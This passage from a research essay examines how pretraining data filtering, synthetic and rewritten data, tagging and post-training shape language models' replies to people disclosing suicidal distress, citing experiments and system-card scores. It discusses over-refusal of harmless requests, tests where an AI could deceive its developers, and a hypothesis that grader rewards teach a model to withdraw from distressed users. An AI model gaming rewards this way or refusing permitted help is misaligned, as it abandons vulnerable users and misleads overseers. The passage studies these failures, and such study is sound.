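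Filtering could also make a model withdraw from distressed people. After pretraining, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

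Rathi and Radford think the task was easy after token removal because the model only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. Their filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing topics within medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. That doesn't matter if a developer wants the model to refuse everything in a field, but in a crisis a chatbot has to distinguish a plea for help from a recovery story, a worried parent's question and a request for instructions. If the filter had removed nearly all crisis talk, a little refusal training might teach the model to turn all of these people away.

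### What happens when developers filter for toxicity

Nobody seems to have measured what a model loses when crisis talk is filtered out of its pretraining data, so the nearest evidence comes from filtering rude and abusive text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of data. They made some of the selections using a classifier that scores text for profanity, insults and threats. The models are tiny by current standards, but the comparison is still useful because the researchers trained each one from scratch.

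Removing more toxic text from the pretraining data made the models produce less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it, even after each model was trained further on the recognition task. The models that recognised it best were trained on data from an inverse filter, which removed the text that was least toxic. The strictest ordinary filter removed 39% of the corpus and lowered scores on unrelated question-answering tasks by 2.7% on average, although some of this loss may have come from having less data.

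The loss of recognition may be fairly small. In a related experiment that left out whole sources, Longpre and colleagues found that removing books, which made up about 7% of the data and contained a lot of strong language, reduced the models' toxic output by 6.2% and their recognition score by 1.3%. A developer worried about offensive language might accept that tradeoff, but it is less attractive if the messages the model no longer recognizes are from people hinting that they are about to kill themselves.

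Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic text might help once post-training is taken into account. They pretrained Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They varied 4chan's share of the data from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their pretraining data rose to 20%, but the toxicity also became easier to suppress. The table compares the models with 0% and 10% 4chan text, using prompts about demographic groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

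| What the researchers did after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Asked for respectful replies in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Trained on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Trained on preferred and rejected replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes, benefited most from the 4chan text. However, strong steering also made the model with 4chan text considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The 4chan text improved the results of training on example replies by less than two points. Adding more 4chan text did not keep helping, and with steering the benefit shrank above 10%. The models with more 4chan text also saw more text overall, which may account for a little of the difference.

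### Entangled features and veiled disclosures

Li and colleagues explain their result through the way models store features, such as whether a text is toxic. A model may represent each feature as a direction in its internal activity. If it has more features than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and measure it for a feature *i* as follows:

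entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other features *j*

Each v is a direction with length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. A value of 0 means feature *i* is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as at least one of them. At 0.8, two directions are about 37 degrees apart, and pushing the model's activity one unit along one of them also moves it 0.8 units along the other.

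The researchers measured entanglement only in a toy model with four dimensions, which had to represent 12 patterns from three artificial sources. Given that geometry, the average entanglement could not be lower than 0.43, and the measured average was about 0.8. When one source supplied very little data, its patterns were more entangled than the rest, but the difference shrank as the researchers added data from that source.

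The researchers tested Olmo-1B indirectly, by training probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to tell toxic text from harmless text. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were about one percentage point more accurate on average than probes on the model trained without it. This is consistent with the model representing toxicity more distinctly, but the improvement is small for so much 4chan text.

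The same mechanism could affect how a model interprets a veiled disclosure. If the corpus contained many farewell letters to colleagues and almost no crisis threads, the model might represent leaving a job and preparing to die along much the same direction. It could then miss the danger, and a developer who tried to make it detect more suicide risk might also make it flag people changing jobs. This is a conjecture, because Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement for suicidal talk or in a real language model.

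Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, used two collections of social media posts to train probes that recognise self-harm posts. They trained the probes on four post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a self-harm post above a post that wasn't about self-harm, where guessing would give 0.5.

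| Model | Collection with more figurative language | Collection with clearer labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.97 |

In the harder collection, the probes mostly missed posts that used metaphors, referred to popular culture, or appeared in a legal or news context. Their false alarms were mostly mental-health advocacy, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. A filter built on these probes would therefore tend to remove advocacy and posts with content warnings while keeping many indirect disclosures.

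Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that "corpus composition" has a large effect on how well models represent self-harm, but they are referring to the two collections of test posts, not the text the models learned from. The study did not vary pretraining data, so it can't show whether more crisis talk in that data would help a model recognise hints.

In the study, Gemma-3-4B was among the best models at distinguishing self-harm posts from others, but it had the weakest separation along any single direction, so the information seems to be spread across many directions. The entanglement measure and steering both treat a feature as one direction, so they may work less well for self-harm in Gemma than they did for toxicity in Olmo-1B.

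### How far does toxicity resemble suicidal talk?

Filtering out crisis talk seems likely to cause a similar loss of recognition, because toxic language and veiled disclosures both use familiar words whose meaning depends on context, and a model needs examples of that context to recognise them. Current models already have some of this ability. GPT-4o-mini, for example, correctly classified the message about a farewell letter. Adding more crisis talk to pretraining might therefore improve recognition only a little, while removing most of it could remove something post-training needs to build on.

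The finding that toxic text makes toxicity easier to suppress is harder to apply to crisis talk. A developer can push a model away from rudeness in almost every conversation, but a model pushed away from everything to do with suicide would avoid the subject with people who need to talk about it. The model should stop agreeing that things are hopeless but still notice and discuss the user's hopelessness. Nobody has shown that a model represents agreeing with hopelessness and recognizing it separately enough for a developer to suppress only the agreement.

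The proportion of text also differs. Li and colleagues got their best results with steering when 4chan made up 10% of the corpus, while pages that Mendu and colleagues classified as promoting self-harm made up at most 1.6% of any corpus they audited. The experiment gives developers no reason to add pro-suicide threads. C4, which Li and colleagues treated as clean, also contains some pages that promote self-harm, so none of the models they compared was trained without such text.

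A closer experiment would replace the 4chan posts with crisis threads and vary their share from zero to a few percent. After giving every model the same post-training, researchers could test each one on pairs of messages that use nearly the same words, one from someone in danger and one from someone who isn't. They should measure both how often the model detects the danger and how often its replies endorse despair, because a filter could improve one and worsen the other.

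### Which labels suit a filter

Method detail is the only one of the six labels drawn from safe-messaging guidelines that filtering suits well. It concerns facts, and the guidelines' evidence is strongest for it. The developer should remove passages instead of whole pages where possible, and keep medical and safety information even if that leaves some method detail in the corpus.

Explanations that attribute a crisis to a single cause are a poor target for filtering, because a filter would also delete many disclosures of distress. Plain disclosures should stay in the data too, since a model needs them to learn how people express distress.

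A developer would want to keep most recovery stories, encouragement to seek help and direct questions about suicide, so removing them would usually be a filtering error. General benchmarks probably wouldn't reveal the loss, but before training, a developer could have people label a few hundred examples of each and check how many the filter removes.

The table distinguishes replies that encourage suicide from plain disclosure but gives them no label, so they have no row. Loss masking may suit these replies better than deletion. The model would still receive the reply and any objections to it as input, so it might learn what incitement looks like, but it would not be trained to predict the reply. Rathi and Radford found that masking removed knowledge less completely than hiding the tokens did. That could be an advantage for incitement, because a model has to understand such a reply to recognise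 the danger when a user quotes one.

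## Can reweighting or rewriting the data do better than removing it?

Filtering can leave a model with fewer bad replies to imitate, but it doesn't supply any good ones. A developer who wants a model to ask a distressed person a question and keep talking after they answer may get further by changing the training data in other ways. The options are to repeat good examples, add synthetic ones (text written by a language model for training), rewrite harmful documents, or tag documents by quality. In experiments on other kinds of behaviour, the last three have mostly worked better than removal alone. Nobody seems to have tried any of them on crisis conversation.

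### Repeating good examples

In the invented mixture described earlier, halving the text from pro-self-harm forums would cut their weight for a message in insider language from about 35% to about 22%. Doubling the peer-support text would have the same effect, because the weights depend on the ratio between the sources. Either change would lower the share of replies that encourage harm from about 15% to 9–10%.

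A developer can double the peer-support text more easily than halve the pro-self-harm text, which is hard to find because it is rare and often warmly worded. Doubling only requires picking out some decent forums, and a wrong choice doesn't delete anything. But repetition is a weak tool, since it would take about ten copies of all the peer-support text to shift the ratio between the two as much as a filter that removes 90% of the pro-self-harm text.

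Most of those copies would not help with this message, because only one peer-forum message in a hundred contains insider language in the example. Repeating only the threads with insider language would have the same effect with a hundredth of the extra text. The most valuable threads are therefore those in which a good reply follows a message that sounds as if it came from a pro-self-harm forum.

There may also be too few good replies to make up much of the training data without heavy repetition. In the Reddit communities that Sharma and colleagues scored, about 12% of comments asked a specific question. At that rate, the r/SuicideWatch comments that Shimgekar and colleagues collected would include some 18,000 such replies, or roughly four million tokens together with the posts they answered. For these to make up 1% of a 50-billion-token midtraining phase, a developer would have to repeat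 each one about 120 times. A model trained on a passage that many times may memorise it and reproduce someone's account of a suicide attempt word for word.

### Adding synthetic examples

*Alignment Pretraining* gives the clearest evidence that adding a small amount of text can change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The researchers tested them on situations in which an AI could misbehave, for instance by deceiving its developers, and offered one good and one bad action.

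For each of 2,671 such questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system in a similar situation chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries. One model's training data included the documents with good choices, and another's included those with bad choices. In each case, they made up about 1% of the text. The filtered model's training data left out documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the pretraining text. The researchers held back another 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents.

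The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives this rate on the first set of questions after all the models received the same post-training, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
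| Unfiltered, plus bad behaviour | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus good behaviour | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and doing both brought little further improvement after post-training. However, average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

Adding the good documents only during midtraining gave about four fifths of the improvement from adding them throughout training, and the resulting model chose badly 14% of the time after post-training. Without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, it gave only about half the improvement. The model then chose badly 24% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model and 13% for the one with good documents throughout.

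Bad documents also had more effect late in training. When the researchers added them only in midtraining, the post-trained model chose badly 42% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model did. A developer who includes crisis conversations in midtraining should therefore check them more carefully than the rest of the corpus.

These results are only an analogy for replies to distress. The models had to pick one of two letters, and one choice was clearly better. A reply to a suicidal person has no single correct wording, and its quality depends partly on what happens over the next few turns. The synthetic documents also closely matched the test situations. Training on fiction about kind and trustworthy AI characters instead worked much less well, perhaps because much of a story goes to plot and scenery. Finally, the synthetic documents described how AI systems behave, whereas forum threads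 show people answering people.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Researchers trained a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then on reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, good documents still helped and bad ones still hurt, though by less. In more realistic chats, the two kinds of document mostly had similar effects, and with either kind, the model behaved at least as well as with neither. In tests of the model as an agent, there was no consistent difference.

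The chat test closest to crisis conversation measures concern for people's well-being in difficult situations, including some about health. On this test, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply make the subject more prominent to the model. If so, adding any crisis talk might help about as much as adding carefully chosen crisis talk. Testing this would require a comparison model trained on the same amount of unselected crisis talk.

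### Rewriting harmful documents

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tried to keep the information in harmful web pages while changing how the pages presented it. Classifiers scored text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 so that the new version explained the risks. It turned text that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone politely refuses a harmful request, and then turned those conversations into essays on why the requests were wrong.

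The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material and gave them all safety training. Even harmless extra training can weaken safety training, so they then trained the models briefly on mathematics and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
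| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral essays | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags on harmful text | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst, which supports the worry that heavy filtering leaves a model unprepared. But much of the improvement came from refusals, which suit a request for a suicide method much better than a disclosure of despair. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests, but when *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested their finished model on different prompts, the model refused 33% of the harmless ones. The same base model refused only 17% after different post-training, so the pretraining data was probably not the main cause.

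Rewriting can also damage a document. One published example turns a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. The opening leaves out the place and date and mentions trees that aren't in the original. The parent partly attributes the killings to "a lack of understanding". Rewriting a crisis thread could similarly add a made-up speaker, soften the account of what happened and put a gentle lesson at the end.

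A developer could instead leave the thread as it is and add a comment assessing it, so that the model trains on both. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* did this for about 10% of its documents. A language model wrote first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, that judged the preceding text against a list of principles, and a marker showed where the voice changed. In a crisis thread, such a comment might point out that a reply sounds caring but treats the person's death as settled.

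In small-scale tests, third-person reflections barely improved the models' grasp of the principles. Reflections on only harmful or only harmless documents also worked less well than reflections on both. If the same holds for crisis conversations, a developer should add reflections to good replies as well as bad ones.

### Tagging documents by quality

Tagging lets a model learn from bad text without writing it by default. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained very small models (124 million parameters) on text with a marker before each sentence showing whether a classifier had rated it good or bad. When they prompted a model with the "good" marker, its writing had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the usual way. Of the methods they compared, including filtering, tagging offered the best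 balance between low toxicity and general ability.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) uses the same formula as the crisis mixture to explain why this works. A tag identifies the source, so the model no longer has to guess it from the user's wording. In the invented example, a model told it was writing on a peer-support forum would encourage harm in 1% of its replies, however much insider language the message contained.

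Tagging individual replies as good or bad could do better still, but labelling errors would limit the gain. Suppose the labeller correctly tagged every good reply but mistook a tenth of the harmful ones for good. Then about 2% of the replies to the insider-language message that were tagged as good would encourage harm.

The main drawback is that developers have to choose the tags before pretraining. If they later want to distinguish replies that ask a question from replies that only refer the user elsewhere, they may have to repeat pretraining. Castillo and colleagues reduce this problem by using software to find 844 groups of features in the text, which cover a wide range of subjects and styles. Their three-billion-parameter model receives these through a separate channel that the words of the conversation can't directly change. It resisted attempts to override its settings better than comparable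 models did.

But if nobody sets the channel, the model predicts the setting from the conversation, so the user's wording matters again. To avoid this, a developer would have to choose one setting for every conversation or detect which ones involve a crisis, and models often miss hints of a crisis.

### When to introduce the new text

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to add the rewritten text, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text alone until adding this material, which they did at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. When the base models generated text in the ordinary way, adding it after 20% or 60% gave the safest results, and never adding it gave the least safe. Adding it at the start worked best with a method that steers away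 from sentences likely to lead to the harmful tag. Models that got the material later also got less of it, but more of it did not consistently make models safer, so timing probably had some effect of its own.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* and *Alignment Pretraining* reach different conclusions about how well a late start works. In the former, a three-billion-parameter model made risky choices in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often when the reflections ran through all of pretraining than when they were added only in midtraining. The difference was about four points in a smaller model with less training. Adding the reflections only in midtraining was enough, however, for resisting attempts to extract harmful content.

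The studies used different texts and tests, so they don't show which pattern a model's replies to distressed users would follow. Midtraining is still the sensible place to start, because researchers can try several data mixtures on one saved model. Training a single *Alignment Pretraining* model from scratch cost about $35,000, and larger models cost far more.

### A mixture for crisis conversation

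The labels drawn from safe-messaging guidelines suggest how a developer could treat each kind of text:

| Material | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Method detail | Remove the passage | A model can reply well without it |
| Plain disclosures | Keep, in order, with their replies | They show how people express distress |
| Direct questions | Add many, with the person's answer and what the helper says next | Most peer replies ask nothing |
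| Encouragement to seek help | Add replies that also invite the person to go on talking | A referral alone can end the conversation |
| Recovery stories | Add some, clearly told by people | The evidence for them is mixed |
| Single-cause explanations | Keep, and add replies that take the problem seriously without agreeing that death is the only way out | People in distress often blame one thing |
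| Replies that encourage harm | Keep a few as context, with a tag or comment, but don't train the model to write them | The model has to recognise them |

Conversations in which the helper asks about the crisis and then keeps talking with the person are the hardest to find. Clinicians and people who have been through a crisis would have to write many of them, perhaps with a language model drafting variations for them to check. Each conversation should run for several turns, because a model that has seen only the opening question may not learn how to respond to a frightening answer.

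Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give some support for using demonstrations. They invented a set of rules for assigning crews to trading voyages and put documents about them into midtraining. When later training left out two of the rules, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model never trained on documents about them. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules instead of demonstrating them.

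Explanations are still worth including. Anthropic reports that documents explaining a model's intended behaviour made later training on examples more effective at every amount tested, from 1,250 examples to 80,000. *Model spec midtraining*, a summary of the same work, adds that two models with identical later training can end up with different values if the documents explain the behaviour differently. A crisis mixture could explain that a helper asks about suicide to understand the danger and keep the person company, not to decide which phone number to give.

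Later training would also have to be consistent with the mixture. Baines and colleagues first trained GLM-4.5-Air on voyages where the crew required by the rules was also the cheapest. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the rules 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 2% of the examples to favour the cheaper crew over the rules, that rate fell to 13%, although the model endorsed the rules in conversation about as often as before. A few replies that only refer people elsewhere might undo the effect of a crisis mixture in the same way. Testers should therefore look at how a model responds to disclosures, not at how it describes a good helper.

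A reasonable first trial would compare mixtures that make up 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of midtraining. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* typically came close to their final scores early in midtraining, so the smaller amounts might be enough.

### Testing for new harms

Repeating peer supporters' replies in the training data could teach a model to claim their suicide attempts or recovery as its own. Testers could send the same disclosures to models trained with and without the repetition and count how often each claims to have been ill, to have felt the same or to have got better. To reduce the risk, developers could clearly mark human speakers in the data and have the assistant say only things about itself that are true of a model.

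False cheer is harder to count. People who write recovery stories have usually recovered, so a corpus full of them would overstate how often things improve. Test messages should include situations that may never improve, such as bereavement or incurable illness. Clinicians and people with experience of suicidal crises could then judge whether the model's replies promise more than anyone can know. The r/SuicideWatch member who said only that life had improved since their own last attempt is a better pattern than a story with a tidy ending.

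Synthetic text can also narrow the range of people a model can respond to well. Saha and colleagues found that AI replies varied much less than human ones, so training on text from a single model could teach only one way to comfort people. Korbak and colleagues warn that reducing the diversity of training data can amplify social biases. *Alignment Pretraining* used six models to write its documents, which may help, but those models could share the same blind spots. Testers should describe the same danger in different dialects, languages and religious terms, and ask people from each group to rate the replies.

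The people whose disclosures go into the mixture also have a claim on how developers use what they wrote. Someone who posts on r/SuicideWatch is asking strangers for support, and hasn't agreed to help train a commercial product. Deliberately picking out people's worst moments and showing them to a model a hundred times weakens the argument that the posts are public, that crawlers collect them anyway and that they may help someone else. Deleting a post doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it.

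Removing names isn't enough to protect the people who wrote the threads. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging reduced the personal information in their models' writing, but their software looked for items such as names, addresses and phone numbers. A town, a job and the date of a death could together identify someone without any of these. Before training on real threads, researchers could add invented disclosures with distinctive details to the training data, repeat them different numbers of times and check how many repetitions it takes for the model to reproduce them.

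Getting people's consent to use their posts would be better than disguising the posts. People could donate old threads or write new accounts, with the right to withdraw them until training begins. Everyone who replied in a donated thread would need to agree too. The SharpTalk study shows that some young people who self-harm will join a forum run for research, though it recruited only 77 of them. Donors would probably be doing better than most people who post in a crisis, which would make false cheer more likely.

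Developers should still repeat only donated and specially written material in training, and should ask people who remember their own crises to write some of it. Synthetic text also requires people's consent if a model writes it by reworking their posts.

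## How far can post-training correct the defaults?

When a chatbot answers a suicidal person badly, developers usually correct it in post-training, because they can start from the model they already have. In OpenAI's tests, this has cut the targeted failures by about half or more. But some of the gains shrank when a new model replaced the old one, and the main published scores don't show whether a model keeps the person talking.

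### From a written policy to a reply

A correction starts with a behaviour policy, a written description of how the model should act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2025 to say more explicitly that the model should watch for indirect signs of suicide risk and support people's real-world relationships. OpenAI also writes detailed guides, called taxonomies, to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is Claude's constitution. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe it as a 20,000-word document on the model's values and character that Anthropic uses in training, both with example replies and with rewards.

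A safety policy changes a model's defaults only when developers use it in training. They can train the model on the text of the policy so that it can reason about the policy before it answers. OpenAI calls this deliberative alignment and reports that its reasoning models trained this way follow the policy more consistently. Developers can also use the policy to choose which replies the model should imitate.

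Clinicians can write some of the replies used in post-training, as they did for ChatGPT. A model trained on these replies learns their length, order and tone as well as their content. If every example opened with the same sentence of sympathy, the model would probably open that way too.

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same message. If someone writes that they can't see the point any more and haven't told anyone, the chosen reply might be "I'm glad you told me. When you say you can't see the point, are you thinking about suicide?" The rejected reply might be "I'm sorry you feel this way. Please contact a crisis line or a mental health professional."

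This pair is useful because the rejected reply contains nothing dangerous. If every rejected reply in the dataset encouraged self-harm, the model would learn not to encourage it, but a bare referral would never be the rejected reply. The developer would also need pairs in which both replies ask a question and only the preferred one explains how to get help. Otherwise, the model might learn to leave out the referral.

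Developers can also have a grader, usually another language model, score new replies against the policy. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Graders can be biased, as with the advantage longer replies had in *DistressBench*. To offset this kind of bias, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (the safety report published with a model), subtracts about three points out of 100 from scores on one health benchmark for every 500 characters a reply runs beyond 2,000. Using such a grader as a reward without a similar correction would probably make replies longer.

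Training with rewards commonly includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. In theory, the best balance between the two is:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a user's hopelessness in 5% of its replies, that these replies receive a reward one point lower than all others, and that β is 0.25. Training would reduce the 5% to about 0.1%. If the pretraining data had produced a model that agreed 20% of the time, the same training would leave about 0.5%. Post-training would make such replies rare in both models, but the second would still give them almost five times as often.

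### Safeguards around the model

Developers also add safeguards that leave the model's default behavior unchanged, such as the classifier that triggers Claude's crisis banner. In 2025, OpenAI announced a router that would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In 2026, it described safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. For now, the summaries cover self-harm and harm to others.

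Companies differ in how much they rely on the model itself and how much on the systems around it. According to a February 2026 comparison by Saltz and Leibowicz, Anthropic tries to stop Claude from agreeing with a user's hopeless thoughts, and uses automated audits to check for this. When a prompt seems very likely to concern self-harm or suicide, Google's Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. Better training data could improve Claude's reply to such a prompt, but it would make little difference to Gemini's, because the redirect replaces the model's reply.

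Human staff rarely step into these conversations. In 2025, OpenAI said that human reviewers looked at conversations about harming others and could refer them to the police, but that it did not refer self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected a suicidal user directly to human support. Apart from a banner or a phone number, the model's reply may be all the help the user gets.

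### OpenAI's results in 2025

OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented attempt to correct replies to distress. The company published three results for suicide and self-harm:

- Clinicians who reviewed 630 replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.
- On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader judged that 91% of the new model's replies followed the taxonomy, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5.
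- In real use, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of the taxonomy became 65% less common.

Only the second result comes close to isolating the effect of post-training, because the August and October versions of GPT-5 presumably came from the same pretraining. The clinicians' comparison also includes every other difference between GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. The estimate from real use includes the effects of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

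OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares these two versions on another set of difficult conversations. Its scores show how often a reply broke none of OpenAI's content policies, as judged by language models. In November 2025, OpenAI published new scores for both versions in the system card for GPT-5.1:

| Subject of the conversation | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | August, new score | October, new score | GPT-5.1 Instant |
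|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 80.5% | 89.0% | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

The first row is the closest to a distress disclosure, but its result is the least secure. The October update at first seemed to have almost halved the failures, but the two versions had identical scores when they were measured again. OpenAI may have changed the conversations or the grader between the two measurements, but either way the improvement is weak evidence.

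The improvement on delusions, psychosis and mania is much too large to explain this way. OpenAI had worked on suicide and self-harm for longer, so there was less left to correct. GPT-5.1 then lost some of the gains on the last two subjects.

Scores in the same system card suggest that routing involves a tradeoff. GPT-5-thinking, which OpenAI had named as an example of a model that might receive conversations showing acute distress, scored 95.9% on intention to self-harm, better than the October default model. But it scored 46.6% on delusions, psychosis and mania, less than half the default model's score. A router would have to distinguish between these crises to avoid sending some people to a model that handles theirs worse.

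OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to guide training and to define success, so its tests can miss faults that the taxonomies leave out. The small test by Stamatis and colleagues, which OpenAI did not design, gave less favourable results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### Long conversations and new models

THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI said its latest models had stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. The chart it published with this claim covers requests for self-harm instructions, which are easier to recognise than despair that builds gradually.

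By 2026, OpenAI had a harder test, in which a simulated user reacts to each reply and tries to draw out bad ones. The score is the share of the model's messages that break no policy. The August 2026 system card gives results for this test and for fixed conversations, where only the last reply is scored. Both tests measure the model without the safeguards around it.

| Model | Self-harm, fixed conversations | Self-harm, simulated long conversations |
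|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 93.2% | 91.1% |

The June update shows how quickly a developer can improve a model. In the long conversations, it reduced the share of messages that broke a policy from about 1 in 7 to 1 in 30. When the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the updated model, the share rose to 1 in 10. Results on the fixed conversations barely changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the increase.

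OpenAI calls this decline statistically significant but says it saw no increase in bad replies when it tested the model with real users. That is somewhat reassuring, since simulated users are deliberately difficult. But OpenAI estimated in 2025 that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A trial of a million messages would include about 500 of these, and the company's software would have to find them before OpenAI could assess the replies.

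Responses about eating disorders seem harder to correct than responses about self-harm, at least for teenagers. In difficult conversations with users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol met OpenAI's standard 80.8% of the time for eating disorders and 98.7% for self-harm. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 63.5% for eating disorders, although OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the models on these tests.

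OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did significantly better than earlier models on tests of veiled disclosures, in which the whole conversation reveals the danger but typically no single message does. OpenAI also tested Astra with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. For teenagers, eating disorders were one of the two areas where Astra improved most over GPT-5.6 Sol.

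Post-training may not be the only reason Astra got better at noticing hints. OpenAI says its work on Astra's alignment extended from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of replies. It doesn't say whether the changes to the data involved crisis conversations, so an outsider can't tell which stage of training produced the improvement.

### Could a correction teach withdrawal?

Most of these scores measure whether a reply broke a policy, so a reply that gives only a helpline number would presumably pass. If a developer used the same measure as a reward, the model might learn that saying very little is the safest way to answer a distressed person.

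Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a grader gives one point for a referral and takes away 20 points if it flags the reply as breaking a policy. A bare referral almost never breaks a policy, so the grader penalises it 0.2% of the time, for an average reward of 0.96. A fuller reply gives the referral but also names the danger and asks about it. The grader penalises it 1.5% of the time, sometimes by mistake, for an average of 0.70. If the two replies were equally likely before training and β is 0.25, the bare referral would end up almost three times as likely as the fuller reply.

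Long conversations would make this worse if the grader penalised the whole conversation for a single bad reply. If each reply has a 1.5% chance of being penalised, a conversation with ten replies has a 14% chance of including at least one that is. The model could avoid most of that risk by giving the person no reason to write back.

This hypothesis would fit the way OLMo-2-32b invited less conversation as its chats went on, but so would other explanations. Developers also know the danger of overcorrecting. OpenAI reports that Astra became safer while refusing fewer harmless requests and adding fewer judgmental caveats. In October 2025, OpenAI published replies to illustrate its improved training. One of them, to someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, suggests several people to contact and ends by asking what feels most frightening.

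Other rewards work in the opposite direction. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that reward models trained on human feedback favour agreeable replies, and that companies may want users to keep chatting. Skilled clinicians acknowledge a person's pain but also gently question distorted beliefs, such as the belief that everyone would be better off without them. A grader that rewarded only warmth and referrals could give no credit for that questioning.

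In the invented example, the developer could reverse the result by giving more than 0.26 points for a suitable question. To test the hypothesis, researchers could train two copies of one model with graders that differ only in the points they give for such a question. They would then count how often each copy invites the person to continue in its first, fifth and tenth replies, and check that harmful replies don't become more common.

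### How well do corrections carry over?

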